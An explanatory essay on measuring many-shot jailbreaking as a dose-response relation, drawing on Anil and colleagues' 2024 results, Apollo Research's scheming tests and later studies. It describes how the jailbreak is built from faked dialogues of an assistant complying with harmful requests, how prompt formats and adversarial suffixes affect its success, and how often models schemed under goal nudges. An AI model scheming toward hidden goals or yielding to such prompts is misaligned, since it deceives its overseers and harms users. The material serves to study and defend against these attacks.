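# Counting In-Context Examples as a Dose in Experiments That Shift Model Behavior

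## How many-shot experiments work and why examples are counted

In a many-shot experiment, researchers put a long series of examples into a language model's prompt and check whether the model's next answer follows the pattern. In safety research, the examples usually show an AI assistant doing something its developers tried to train it not to do, such as helping with a crime or insulting the user. The researchers vary the number of examples, written *n*, from one or none to several hundred, and record how often the unwanted behavior appears at each number. On a graph, the results resemble a drug trial's dose-response curve, with the number of examples in place of the dose.

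### Terms

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. A many-shot prompt has to fit inside it, which is why these experiments are recent. At the start of 2023, a typical window held around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, when Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described the technique for a general audience, some windows held a million tokens. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists 2 million tokens for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 10 million for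 Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

In-context learning happens when a model adjusts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the internal numbers set during training. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word into French, even without being asked.

Chat models receive text in labeled turns, or roles. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, describe the usual ones: a system turn for authoritative instructions, user turns for requests, and assistant turns for the model's replies, with special tokens marking the boundaries. Models learn to treat the roles differently during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant with safe defaults. In this stage, developers train the model on good sample replies and then reward it for producing good replies of its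 own. The assistant turns used in post-training therefore mostly contain good behavior, while a many-shot prompt fills its assistant turns with bad behavior.

Papers in this literature often express probabilities as negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) or log-odds. The NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an answer. A probability of 1 in 100 gives an NLL of about 4.6, and 1 in 2 gives about 0.7, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that a behavior occurs divided by the probability that it does not. A behavior that occurs 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of about −1.4; at 50%, the log-odds are zero. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, prefer log-odds to percentages because rises from 1% to 2% and from 33% to 50% both roughly double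 the odds, although the second is seventeen times as large in percentage points.

### The 2024 experiment

The many-shot method takes its name from the experiment in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). A jailbreak is any technique for getting a model past its safety training. Earlier researchers had tried this jailbreak with a handful of examples, and newer, longer context windows made hundreds possible.

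The team first built a large set of questions paired with answers in which an assistant behaves badly. They generated most of the pairs with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training to avoid harm. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and the model under test, and added one more question at the end. The model received all of this as a single input, and it had written none of the replies attributed to it. Ordinary chat apps do not let users insert a false history, so the method in its basic form requires developer access to the model.

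Most of the runs used Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. Llama 2's series ended early because its context window held only 4,096 tokens, while the longest prompts for Claude ran to nearly 70,000.

Comparing counts is fair only if the final questions are equally hard at every count. So to measure how often the models misbehaved, the researchers built the longest prompt for each final question first, then cut examples from the front to make the shorter ones. The 64-example prompt contains the last 64 examples of the 128-example prompt, followed by the same question. Ackerman and Panickssery nested their prompts in a similar way when they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, with counts from 0 to 48.

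Anil and colleagues used three sets of test material. One consisted of requests for harmful help in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The helpful-only model wrote about 2,500 questions per category, and the researchers checked 200 from each by hand to confirm that a direct answer would do harm.

The personality set comes from yes/no questions that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Most test for psychopathy, and the rest cover traits such as narcissism and Machiavellianism. The unwanted behavior here is a one-word answer that a model answering at random would give about half the time, so a 50% rate is not comparable to a 50% rate on the requests for harmful help.

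For the insult set, the team paired 568 harmless human-written questions, including one about Cantonese opera, with abusive replies. The final question gives the model no reason to refuse, so the only problem with an abusive answer is its manner.

### Two measures of the response

The harmful-response rate is the share of final questions that get the unwanted behavior. For harmful requests, the researchers showed Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labeled cases, then had it separate refusals from potentially harmful replies. It classified about 98% of 2,000 other hand-labeled replies correctly. The researchers used a separate yes/no prompt to identify insults. The rates for harmful requests to Claude 2.0, in percent, were as follows.

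| Examples (n) | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

On the other material, the models' behavior shifted after fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples, and all five models came close to 100% on the psychopathy questions with enough examples.

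The top rows of the table show where the rate fails as an instrument. In the first column it sits at or near zero up to 16 examples (0.4% is one reply in 256), so it cannot reveal whether those examples had a small effect or none. NLL can. For this measure the researchers do not let the model write anything. They take a harmful answer prepared in advance and compute the probability that the model assigns to it, given the examples and the final question:

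$$\text{NLL}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right]$$

Here the *q*s and *a*s are the questions and answers in the examples, *q\** is the final question, and *a\** is its prepared answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws of examples and final questions. In most of the experiments, the examples and final questions came from the same pool.

The calculation takes little compute because a model assigns a probability to every token based on the text before it. The tenth answer in a long prompt is in effect a final answer with nine examples before it, so a single pass through the prompt gives a measurement at each answer's position.

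The NLL of an answer is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens, so a long answer can have a high NLL even when the model is close to certain of each token. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the NLL of the whole answer is about 10.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 38,000. Whole insulting or deceptive answers in the experiment have NLLs in the hundreds. These values mean little on their own but are useful for measuring how NLL falls as *n* grows. Anil and colleagues found that it falls along a power law.

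NLL has its own weakness, because it measures only how likely the model is to produce one particular wording. It can drop because the model has become more likely to comply, or because the examples have taught it the length and style of the answers. A model that would comply in quite different words still gets a high NLL. The harmful-response rate is the better guide to what a model would do.

These figures no longer describe any current product. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had put mitigations in place, and that one technique, which classifies and modifies the prompt before the model receives it, had cut the attack success rate in one case from 61% to 2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also attributes an increasing share of the capability gains since January 2025 to post-training. The success rate doesn't always climb steadily with the number of examples, as it does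 in the table. In one test in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B complied with 61% of harmful requests after a single example, 2% after 16, and 88% after 128.

### Why the count appeals to researchers

Researchers have many other ways to push a model toward bad behavior, most of which rely on wording. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tests them for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the people in charge do not share. Meinke and colleagues there released a set of these tests in December 2024, and Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) applied them to newer models. In the No Nudge setting, the prompt gives the model a goal, such as advancing renewable energy around the world. In the Strong Goal Nudge setting, the prompt also tells the model to make sure it succeeds in the long term, and adds, "Nothing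 else matters." One test also has a No Goal version.

Prompts with no goal, a goal, and a nudged goal can be ranked by how hard they push the model. But nobody can say whether the nudged prompt pushes twice as hard as the one with only a goal, or whether adding a goal increases the pressure more than adding a nudge does. Apollo Research compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one and found that the released version schemed about half as often when the prompt contained no nudge. Under the strong nudge, there was no significant difference. With only these two conditions, the results can't show how strong a nudge has to be before the improvement disappears.

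Later work has added levels without adding units. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, built 400 scenarios in which a model can receive no hint, a light hint or a detailed hint about how to pursue a hidden goal. Going from light to detailed raised the scheming rate of OpenAI's o1 from 70.85% to 97.98%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 63.12% to 68.68%. Perhaps Claude resists hints better. Perhaps the detailed hints added little that Claude could use. Without a measure of how much more hint the detailed version contains, the gap is hard to interpret. Even the ranking is less secure than it looks, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 75.65% of scenarios when it had a goal and no hint at all. (The setups differ in other respects, such as whether the prompt contains a threat, so this does not prove that hints reduce scheming.)

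The same difficulty affects the statistics in *Propensity Inference*. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied twelve features of a model's situation across 23 models and more than 600,000 samples. Their instructions against misbehavior come in five versions, and so do their instructions about acting independently. The analysis measures the response in log-odds, but it estimates a separate effect for every version because the wording has no numerical scale. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) grades its misleading cues as weak, medium and strong. Its 972,000 responses make the estimate for each grade more precise, but they don't measure how far apart the grades are.

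An example count seems to solve this problem. It has a natural zero and an obvious unit, and 128 examples are twice as many as 64. Scales on which differences or ratios have meaning, and not only order, are called cardinal scales. With one, a researcher can fit a curve, estimate values between the measured points and extend the curve to forecast results beyond them, which a label such as "very strong" for a goal nudge would not allow. Ackerman and Panickssery made such a forecast after training Llama 3.1 8B to resist many-shot prompts. They projected that on one test set the jailbreak would begin to work again at around 256 examples, which would take about four times as much text as their setup allowed.

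Other quantities can serve as doses too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity and increased its strength in numbered steps, which they call doses. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while a random pattern of equal size had no effect at any step. That method requires access to the model's internals, but adding examples requires only a prompt, so the number of examples is one of the few numerical quantities that outsiders can vary in a closed commercial system.

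Whether the number of examples can be compared to a drug dose depends on whether the count measures dose accurately and on what the examples are a dose of. The hundredth example may not have the same effect as the first, and one researcher's 64 examples may not be equivalent to another's. Adding examples may put more pressure on a model to misbehave, or it may change the task the model infers from the prompt.

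## What it takes for a count to measure a dose

The number of examples in a prompt may or may not measure their combined effect on the model's tendency to misbehave, whatever the mechanism.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale only ranks things. Stevens's example is mineral hardness, where harder minerals get higher numbers and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. The no-goal, goal and nudged-goal prompts in Apollo Research's tests form an ordinal scale at best.

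On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10° because the zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. Stevens puts counting first among the ratio scales, giving eggs, pennies and apples as examples of things we count.

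Statisticians have argued about this scheme ever since, mostly over which calculations it should permit. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use in the design of statistical software. The part that matters for example counts is Stevens's requirement that an interval scale have an operation that establishes when two differences are equal. For the thermometer, that operation is marking off equal volumes of expansion in the fluid.

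### Counting examples and measuring their push

By Stevens's definitions, *n* is a ratio scale of examples. It does not follow that *n* is a cardinal measure of push.

Stevens was writing about a similar gap. From 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent years debating whether anyone could measure human sensations, using loudness as its test case. Physicists can measure sound intensity on a ratio scale, but doubling the intensity does not make a sound seem twice as loud. The sone scale, which Stevens and Davis published in 1938, therefore measures loudness separately, by having listeners judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. Like sound intensity, the example count is a quantity the experimenter controls, and a scale for its effect needs a separate measuring operation.

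To treat *n* as a dose, researchers need a rule that relates increases in *n* to increases in push. The simplest rule would be that every example adds the same amount of push, so ten more examples matter as much after the first hundred as after the first ten. Another would be that every doubling of *n* adds the same amount, which would make the logarithm of *n* the proper dose scale. Both rules assume that the examples are interchangeable. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* notes that a count of apples gives only a ranking of the amount of apple, because apples differ in size.

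### Testing the rules on one set of results

In the 2024 experiment by Anil and colleagues, the rates for deceptive requests to Claude 2.0 are a convenient test. They rise at every step from 8 examples onward.

| Examples (n) | Harmful replies out of 256 | Rate | 95% margin | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1.17% | 0.4–3.4% | −4.43 |
| 16 | 15 | 5.86% | 3.6–9.4% | −2.78 |
| 32 | 47 | 18.36% | 14.1–23.6% | −1.49 |
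| 64 | 94 | 36.72% | 31.1–42.8% | −0.54 |
| 128 | 131 | 51.17% | 45.1–57.2% | 0.05 |
| 205 | 186 | 72.66% | 66.9–77.8% | 0.98 |

Anil and colleagues published no error bars, reasoning that trends across many datasets were more valuable than precision on one. The margins above are Wilson intervals, a standard margin of error for a proportion, and assume 256 replies at each count. The paper mentions samples of 512, but every rate it reports for harmful requests is a multiple of 1/256, which would be unlikely with 512 replies.

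If one of the rules held, the steps between rows would be equal on that rule's scale. The next table gives the size of each step in four ways. The last step, from 128 to 205, is only about two-thirds of a doubling, so its per-doubling figures are scaled up to be comparable with the others.

| Step | Percentage points per added example | Percentage points per doubling | Log-odds per added example | Log-odds per doubling |
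|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.59 | 4.7 | 0.207 | 1.66 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.080 | 1.28 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.57 | 18.4 | 0.030 | 0.95 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.23 | 14.5 | 0.009 | 0.59 |
| 128 to 205 | 0.28 | 31.6 | 0.012 | 1.37 |

None of the four columns is constant. An example added between 16 and 32 raises the rate more than three times as much as one added between 64 and 128. In log-odds, the effect of an added example falls by a factor of more than 20. Doubling the number of examples adds 4.7 points at the start of the series and about 32 at the end. These differences are much too large to be sampling error.

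The steps are closest to equal when measured as log-odds per doubling, with the largest less than three times the smallest. Sampling error could matter here, because the first step depends on only 3 harmful replies at 8 examples, and its true size could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.9. If every doubling added the same log-odds, and the six rates came from independent samples, steps at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence against a constant increase per doubling, and the results don't otherwise support one.

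The samples were not independent, however. The same final questions appear at every count, and a question that is hard to jailbreak at 64 examples is probably hard at 128 too, which makes the steps between counts more precise than the calculation assumes. But the published sampling procedure moves along a single shuffled list one pair at a time, so the prompts for neighboring questions share most of their examples. An unusually effective run of examples would affect many of the 256 replies, making the true margins wider.

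Researchers can always find a scale on which the steps are equal. They could relabel the rate at 8 examples as 1, the rate at 16 as 2, the rate at 32 as 3, and so on, so that each doubling up to 128 adds one unit. This relabeling keeps the rates in order, so it is a valid ordinal scale, but the steps are equal only because the labels were chosen to make them equal. A scale with equal steps is informative only if researchers choose it before they see the curve, or if it also straightens curves that they did not use to build it.

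### The Hill equation and the median effective count

Pharmacologists do not expect every milligram of a drug to have the same effect. They usually plot the response against the logarithm of the dose, so that equal distances on the graph are equal ratios of dose, and fit an S-shaped curve called the Hill equation. *The interaction of AB-680, a CD73 inhibitor, with NBTI*, on drugs that affect the contraction of heart muscle, uses the classical form:

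$$E = E_{\max} \cdot \frac{c^h}{c^h + EC_{50}^{\,h}}$$

*E* is the effect at concentration *c*, and $E_{\max}$ is the largest effect the drug can produce. $EC_{50}$ is the concentration that produces half of that effect, and the Hill coefficient *h* sets how steep the curve is.

For a many-shot experiment, the example count *n* takes the place of the concentration and the harmful-response rate *p* takes the place of the effect. If the highest possible rate is 100%, the equation rearranges to

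$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = h\,(\ln n - \ln n_{50})$$

where $n_{50}$ is the count at which the rate reaches 50%. The log-odds then form a straight line against the logarithm of the count, and each doubling adds 0.69*h*. The last column of the table above is therefore a test of the Hill equation. Fitted to all six deception rates, the equation gives an *h* of about 1.4 and an $n_{50}$ of about 106. Step by step, *h* ranges from 0.9 to 2.4.

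Drug curves can also bend. In *HIV-1 CA Inhibitors Are Antagonized by Inositol Phosphate Stabilization*, which uses the same rearrangement, two drugs produced curves with two phases. The researchers fitted a separate line to each phase, using at least three concentrations and nine data points per line. The deception series has only six points, too few to tell a second phase from noise.

The equation has two further problems as a description of examples. A logarithmic scale cannot include zero, so the fit leaves out prompts with no examples, the one condition that makes *n* a ratio scale. The equation also assumes a 100% ceiling. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau on harmful requests, even with prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, so their results cannot show where the curve levels off.

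The median effective dose makes fewer assumptions. In a trial where each subject either responds or doesn't, it is the dose at which half respond. In a many-shot experiment, the final questions are the subjects, and the median effective count is the number of examples at which half of the questions elicit the unwanted behavior. Rescaling the response can't change this count, because half of the questions is still half on any scale.

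For insults from Claude 2.0, the median effective count is about 8. For deceptive requests, the nearest count tested is 128, and interpolating between 64 and 128 gives about 120. The same method gives about 93 for discrimination and 168 for illegal or regulated goods. Violent or hateful requests reached only 39% at 205 examples, so their median is higher than any count tested. For the yes/no personality questions, the threshold should be 75%, halfway between chance and certainty.

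### When one example is worth several of another kind

Pharmacologists call the ratio of two median doses relative potency. Here the medians are 8 examples for insults and 128 for deception, so the ratio would make an example of an insult sixteen times as potent as an example of deception. Pharmacologists report such a ratio only when it holds at every level of response, not just at the median. If one preparation is twice as potent as another, for instance, half the amount must produce the same effect at every level. On a graph with a logarithmic dose axis, the two curves then have the same shape, and one is the other moved sideways.

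Laboratories check this before they calculate a potency. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, on a cancer drug, required statisticians to show that the curves matched in steepness and in their upper and lower limits. *Harmonization of Multiple SARS-CoV-2 Reference Materials Using the WHO IS (NIBSC 20/136)* excluded any sample whose slope differed from the standard's by more than 20%. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, on a vaccine ingredient, required the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the slopes to fall between 0.67 and 1.50, so an imprecise experiment couldn't pass just by failing to detect a difference.

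Insults and deception fail the condition. According to Anil and colleagues, the insult rate passed 50% at about 8 examples but did not pass 90% until 256 (the caption to their graph gives 205 as the end of the series). That corresponds to a Hill coefficient of about 0.6, less than half the value for deception. Deception took about 13 times as many examples as insults to reach the fitted 50% point. If its curve continued along the fitted line, it would reach 90% at about 510 examples, which is only twice as many as insults took, so no single number describes how much more powerful the insult examples are.

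The problem also arises between two kinds of harmful request. At 32 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 18.4% of the deceptive requests and 8.2% of the discriminatory ones. At 128 examples, it complied with 51.2% of the deceptive requests and 64.5% of the discriminatory ones. Sampling error cannot easily explain either gap. Because the two curves cross, one cannot be a sideways copy of the other.

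The same number of examples can produce a different response from the same model when the examples and the test change, so a count means little without a description of both. A separate group within the research team repeated the experiment with 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of jailbreak tests. They wrote their own code, took their examples from compliant replies that HarmBench had released, and used GPT-4 as the grader. With 128 examples, the success rate on Claude 2.0 was 31%, compared with 29% to 64% across the four categories of the original material.

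Relative potency may work better for changes in format. Anil and colleagues rewrote the prompts for the insult test by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating the labels into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". They plotted NLL against the example count with both axes logarithmic, and the lines had different heights but nearly the same slope. Parallel lines are also sideways shifts of one another, so changing the format had roughly the same effect as multiplying every example count by a fixed number. The altered formats seemed to make the jailbreak more effective, so that number would be greater than one. But the evidence is a graph for one behavior, without the formal check that a vaccine laboratory would require.

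### Conjoint measurement

Relative potency compares two kinds of dose but doesn't explain the dose scale itself. Additive conjoint measurement offers a way to build that scale. *Fundamental Measurement* traces the problem to the physicist Norman Campbell, who held in 1920 that basic measurement requires a physical process of addition, such as laying rods end to end. Researchers can't physically add sensations, or pushes on a language model. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't need physical addition. When two factors jointly affect a response, researchers can use each factor to measure the other, even if they know only the order of the responses.

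Suppose an experiment varies both the number of examples and the goal in the prompt, and gets the harmful-response rates below. The numbers are invented.

| Examples (n) | No goal | Goal | Nudged goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 32 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| 128 | 50% | 73% | 95% |

With a plain goal, going from 8 to 32 examples raises the rate from 5% to 27%. Adding the nudge to the goal at 8 examples also raises it from 5% to 27%, so the nudge has the same effect as going from 8 to 32 examples. From 32 examples and a plain goal, either adding the nudge or going to 128 examples raises the rate from 27% to 73%, so the nudge also has the same effect as going from 32 to 128. If the nudge contributes the same amount at 8 and at 32 examples, the two increases in the example count are equal steps. Stevens required this kind of operation, and it works without assuming that either percentages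 or log-odds are the right scale for the response.

Formally, the theory applies if some increasing transformation φ of the response turns the joint effect into a sum:

$$\varphi(P_{a,x}) = f(a) + g(x)$$

Here *a* is an example count, *x* is a version of the goal, and $P_{a,x}$ is the rate when the prompt contains both. In the invented table, φ can be the log-odds function. Each doubling of *a* then adds 1 to *f*, the goal adds 1 to *g*, and the nudge adds 2 more.

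Whether such a transformation exists is something that data can refute. If more examples raise the rate under one version of the goal, they must raise it under all of them. A further condition, called double cancellation, involves three counts (*a*, *b*, *c*) and three versions of the goal (*x*, *y*, *z*). Suppose that *a* with *y* produces at least as high a rate as *b* with *x*, and that *b* with *z* produces at least as high a rate as *c* with *y*. Then *a* with *z* must produce at least as high a rate as *c* with *x*. The reason is simple algebra:

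$$f(a)+g(y) \ge f(b)+g(x), \qquad f(b)+g(z) \ge f(c)+g(y)$$

Adding the two inequalities and canceling $f(b)$ and $g(y)$ leaves $f(a)+g(z) \ge f(c)+g(x)$. If conditions like this hold, along with some technical conditions on how finely the factors can vary, $f$ and $g$ are interval scales with a common unit.

Some of the 2024 results bear on these conditions, although the researchers didn't set out to test them. Because the lines for the different formats are parallel, the effects of format and example count add on the logarithm of NLL. Anil and colleagues also fitted a formula in which NLL is the sum of one term that depends on the number of examples and another that depends on model size. The formula worked well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did not seem to work on the psychopathy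 questions, the one unwanted behavior they tried it on. This rules out a simple sum on NLL, but a sum on some transformation of NLL might still fit.

The team's test of examples combined with an adversarial suffix points to a different kind of failure. An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, found by automated search, that tends to make a model comply. The suffix greatly increased the probability of harmful answers when the prompt had no examples, but had mixed effects when there were some. If a suffix raises that probability at one count and lowers it at another, no order-preserving transformation can make the effects of suffix and count additive, because it can't undo the reversal. The suffix may have been poorly matched to its place in the prompt. When the researchers searched for a suffix using a prompt that already had ten examples, its effect no longer depended strongly on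 the count.

A deliberate test would vary the number of examples and a second factor in a full grid, as in the invented table. The second factor could be a nudge, a format, or a measured change to the model's internal activity. The test would also need many more replies than usual. Near a rate of 50%, 256 replies give a margin of about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so the order of two cells that differ by 5 points would be uncertain. Cutting the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 replies per cell. Cells at 0% or 100% are no use because their true order is hidden.

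If examples and nudges passed such a test, researchers could use the number of examples to measure a nudge's strength. In the invented table, the nudge has the same effect as quadrupling the count, and adding the goal has the same effect as doubling it. Researchers could then say that the nudge adds twice as much push as the goal, a comparison that the ordinal labels alone can't support.

The result would still hold only for the model, the examples and the behavior tested, and a different second factor might not combine additively with examples. The scale would have equal intervals but no true zero, so it would allow comparisons between two increases in push but not the claim that one prompt pushes twice as hard as another. The equal intervals would also be in *f(n)*, not *n*. In the invented table, each doubling of *n* adds the same amount of push, so the hundredth example adds far less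 than the tenth.

Additivity also would not show what the examples are a dose of. Their effect could add to that of a nudge because they put more pressure on the model or because they change the task the model infers from its prompt.

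## The power law and what it describes

Anil and colleagues found a scale on which the steps between example counts come out close to equal. Once a prompt held enough examples, each doubling of their number multiplied the NLL of the unwanted answer by about the same factor. A relation of this kind is a power law, and the researchers wrote it as

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" proposed using the law to forecast how many examples a jailbreak needs and to judge defenses by how they change the curve. Both uses depend on what a falling negative log-likelihood means, which differs between a one-word answer and a whole paragraph.

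### What the parameters mean

The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls. Each doubling of *n* halves the first term if α is 1 and multiplies it by 0.71 if α is 0.5. *K* is a floor that the NLL approaches but never reaches. With a *K* of 0.7 and a one-word answer, the probability of that word stays below about 50% however long the prompt gets. *C* scales the first term and equals the NLL after one example when *K* is zero.

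With *K* at zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\ln \text{NLL}(n) = \ln C - \alpha \ln n$$

Researchers therefore speak of the intercept, which *C* determines, and the slope, which is −α. If *K* is above zero, the line bends and levels off. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how a model behaves with no examples. Strictly, the intercept corresponds to a prompt with one example, and the formula can't describe a prompt with none because the NLL would be infinite at *n* = 0.

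Rearranging the formula gives the number of examples that brings the NLL down to a chosen target, again with *K* at zero:

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{\text{NLL}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The next table uses a target of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for a one-word answer.

| C | Examples at α = 1 | Examples at α = 0.5 | Examples at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
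| 8 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

At an α of 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the target. At 0.25, it multiplies the number by 16. A defense that only raises *C* therefore delays the jailbreak, with a longer delay when α is smaller, while one that raises *K* above the target prevents it.

### Where the law appears

The pattern is clearest on the yes/no questions about psychopathy, where the results for all five models settled onto straight lines on log-log axes. Claude 2.0's results also formed straight lines on the other personality traits and on all four categories of harmful requests, where the slopes were similar despite the very different content. The team had to leave out Google's models because outside developers could not get the log-probabilities that the calculation requires.

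The law holds for ordinary tasks as well as bad behavior. Anil and colleagues found it on six benchmarks: LogiQA (logical reasoning about short passages), TruthfulQA, Winogrande, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK (true-or-false claims that test common sense). They used the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, so no safety training could interfere with the right answers. The researchers took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanisms as other in-context learning. It also means that a power law alone cannot show that examples are gradually weakening a model's resistance, because the law also appears when the model has no resistance.

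Ackerman and Panickssery found the relation again on Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a power law to the error of video models as the number of examples grows. In one test, each doubling of the examples cut the error by 5.9%, which corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.09.

Accuracy tends to flatten sooner. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, across 12 versions of Llama 2, the first few examples help a lot and later ones add little, although arithmetic benefits for longer than translation or common-sense reasoning. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-5-mini by about 4.7% and that of o3-mini by about 1.8%, although o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512. A model that the researchers trained specifically to learn from many examples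 gained more than 15%. Flat accuracy is consistent with a power law in NLL, because the probability of the correct answer can keep rising after it has become the model's most likely answer. A steady fall in NLL may therefore change the model's behavior very little.

### Model size and prompt format

Anil and colleagues fitted the law to Claude 2.0 models of five sizes. On many tasks the larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of misbehaving. The researchers found this worrying because it suggests that the problem gets worse as models get larger.

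They fitted a formula that adds a term for examples to a term for model size, using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula gives every model size the same exponent, which complicates the finding.

Models with the same exponent can still have different slopes on a log-log graph. Suppose that adding examples cuts the first term from 10 to 5 in every model, and that the size term is 10 for a small model and 2 for a large one. The small model's NLL falls from 20 to 15, a drop of 25%, and the large model's falls from 12 to 7, a drop of 42%. The large model's steeper slope makes it look like the faster learner, although the examples lowered both NLLs by 5. The summed formula failed on the psychopathy questions, so the steeper slopes there may reflect a real difference in learning.

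Larger models are not always more responsive to context, either. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) fits power laws to Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters and finds that larger models are influenced less by counterfactual context but more by random context.

When Anil and colleagues changed the format of the insult test, Claude 2.0's line moved up or down but kept nearly the same slope. When the slope is shallow, even a small upward shift means the model needs many more examples to reach the same NLL. If α is 0.08, a format that raises the NLL by 5% requires about 1.8 times as many examples, and one that raises it by 20% requires almost ten times as many.

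The team also examined how a model processes unfamiliar labels. They replaced "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", in 100 conversations and compared the model's internal activity at the new labels with its activity at the real ones. Within the first few exchanges, the activity at the new labels came to resemble the activity at the labels they replaced. This happened even when the assistant's message came first, which is not the usual order. Some of the effect of the early examples therefore comes from helping the model interpret the prompt.

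On Llama 3.1 8B, the lines stayed parallel in only some of the tests. Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the standard role markers with invented ones and measured the NLL per token. On the insult test, the slope was −0.013 with either kind of marker. On three sets of harmful requests, the invented markers made the slope significantly flatter. They also made the jailbreak less effective, whereas in Claude 2.0 the altered formats seemed to make it more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the smaller model sometimes fails to infer what the new markers mean.

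### The bounded law and the toy attention model

To cover prompts with few examples or none, Anil and colleagues proposed a bounded power law:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

With no examples, the NLL is *C* + *K*, a finite number. When *n* is much larger than $n_c$, the curve becomes an ordinary power law. If *C* is 5, $n_c$ is 8, α is 1 and *K* is zero, the first 8 examples halve the NLL to 2.5, the next 16 halve it again, and the next 32 halve it once more. On the psychopathy questions, this curve matched the results for four sizes of an older model family, even with few examples. The researchers acknowledged that it might fit better because it has an extra parameter.

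To explain why a language model would follow a power law, they also built a simplified mathematical model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens while it processes a new one. In the simplified model, information about each example collects at the example's last token. A single attention head, one of the many units that carry out attention, then averages that information over all the examples, weighting each equally. The rest of the network uses that average to answer the final question.

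An average of *n* random examples differs from the long-run average by an error whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, and what remains is a small shift proportional to the variance. The expected probability of the unwanted answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}[P_n] \approx P_\infty + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $P_\infty$ is the probability with unlimited examples, and *c* depends on how much the examples vary and how sharply the answer responds to them. As long as $P_\infty$ is not zero, the NLL approaches its own limit at the same rate, which makes it a power law with an exponent of 1.

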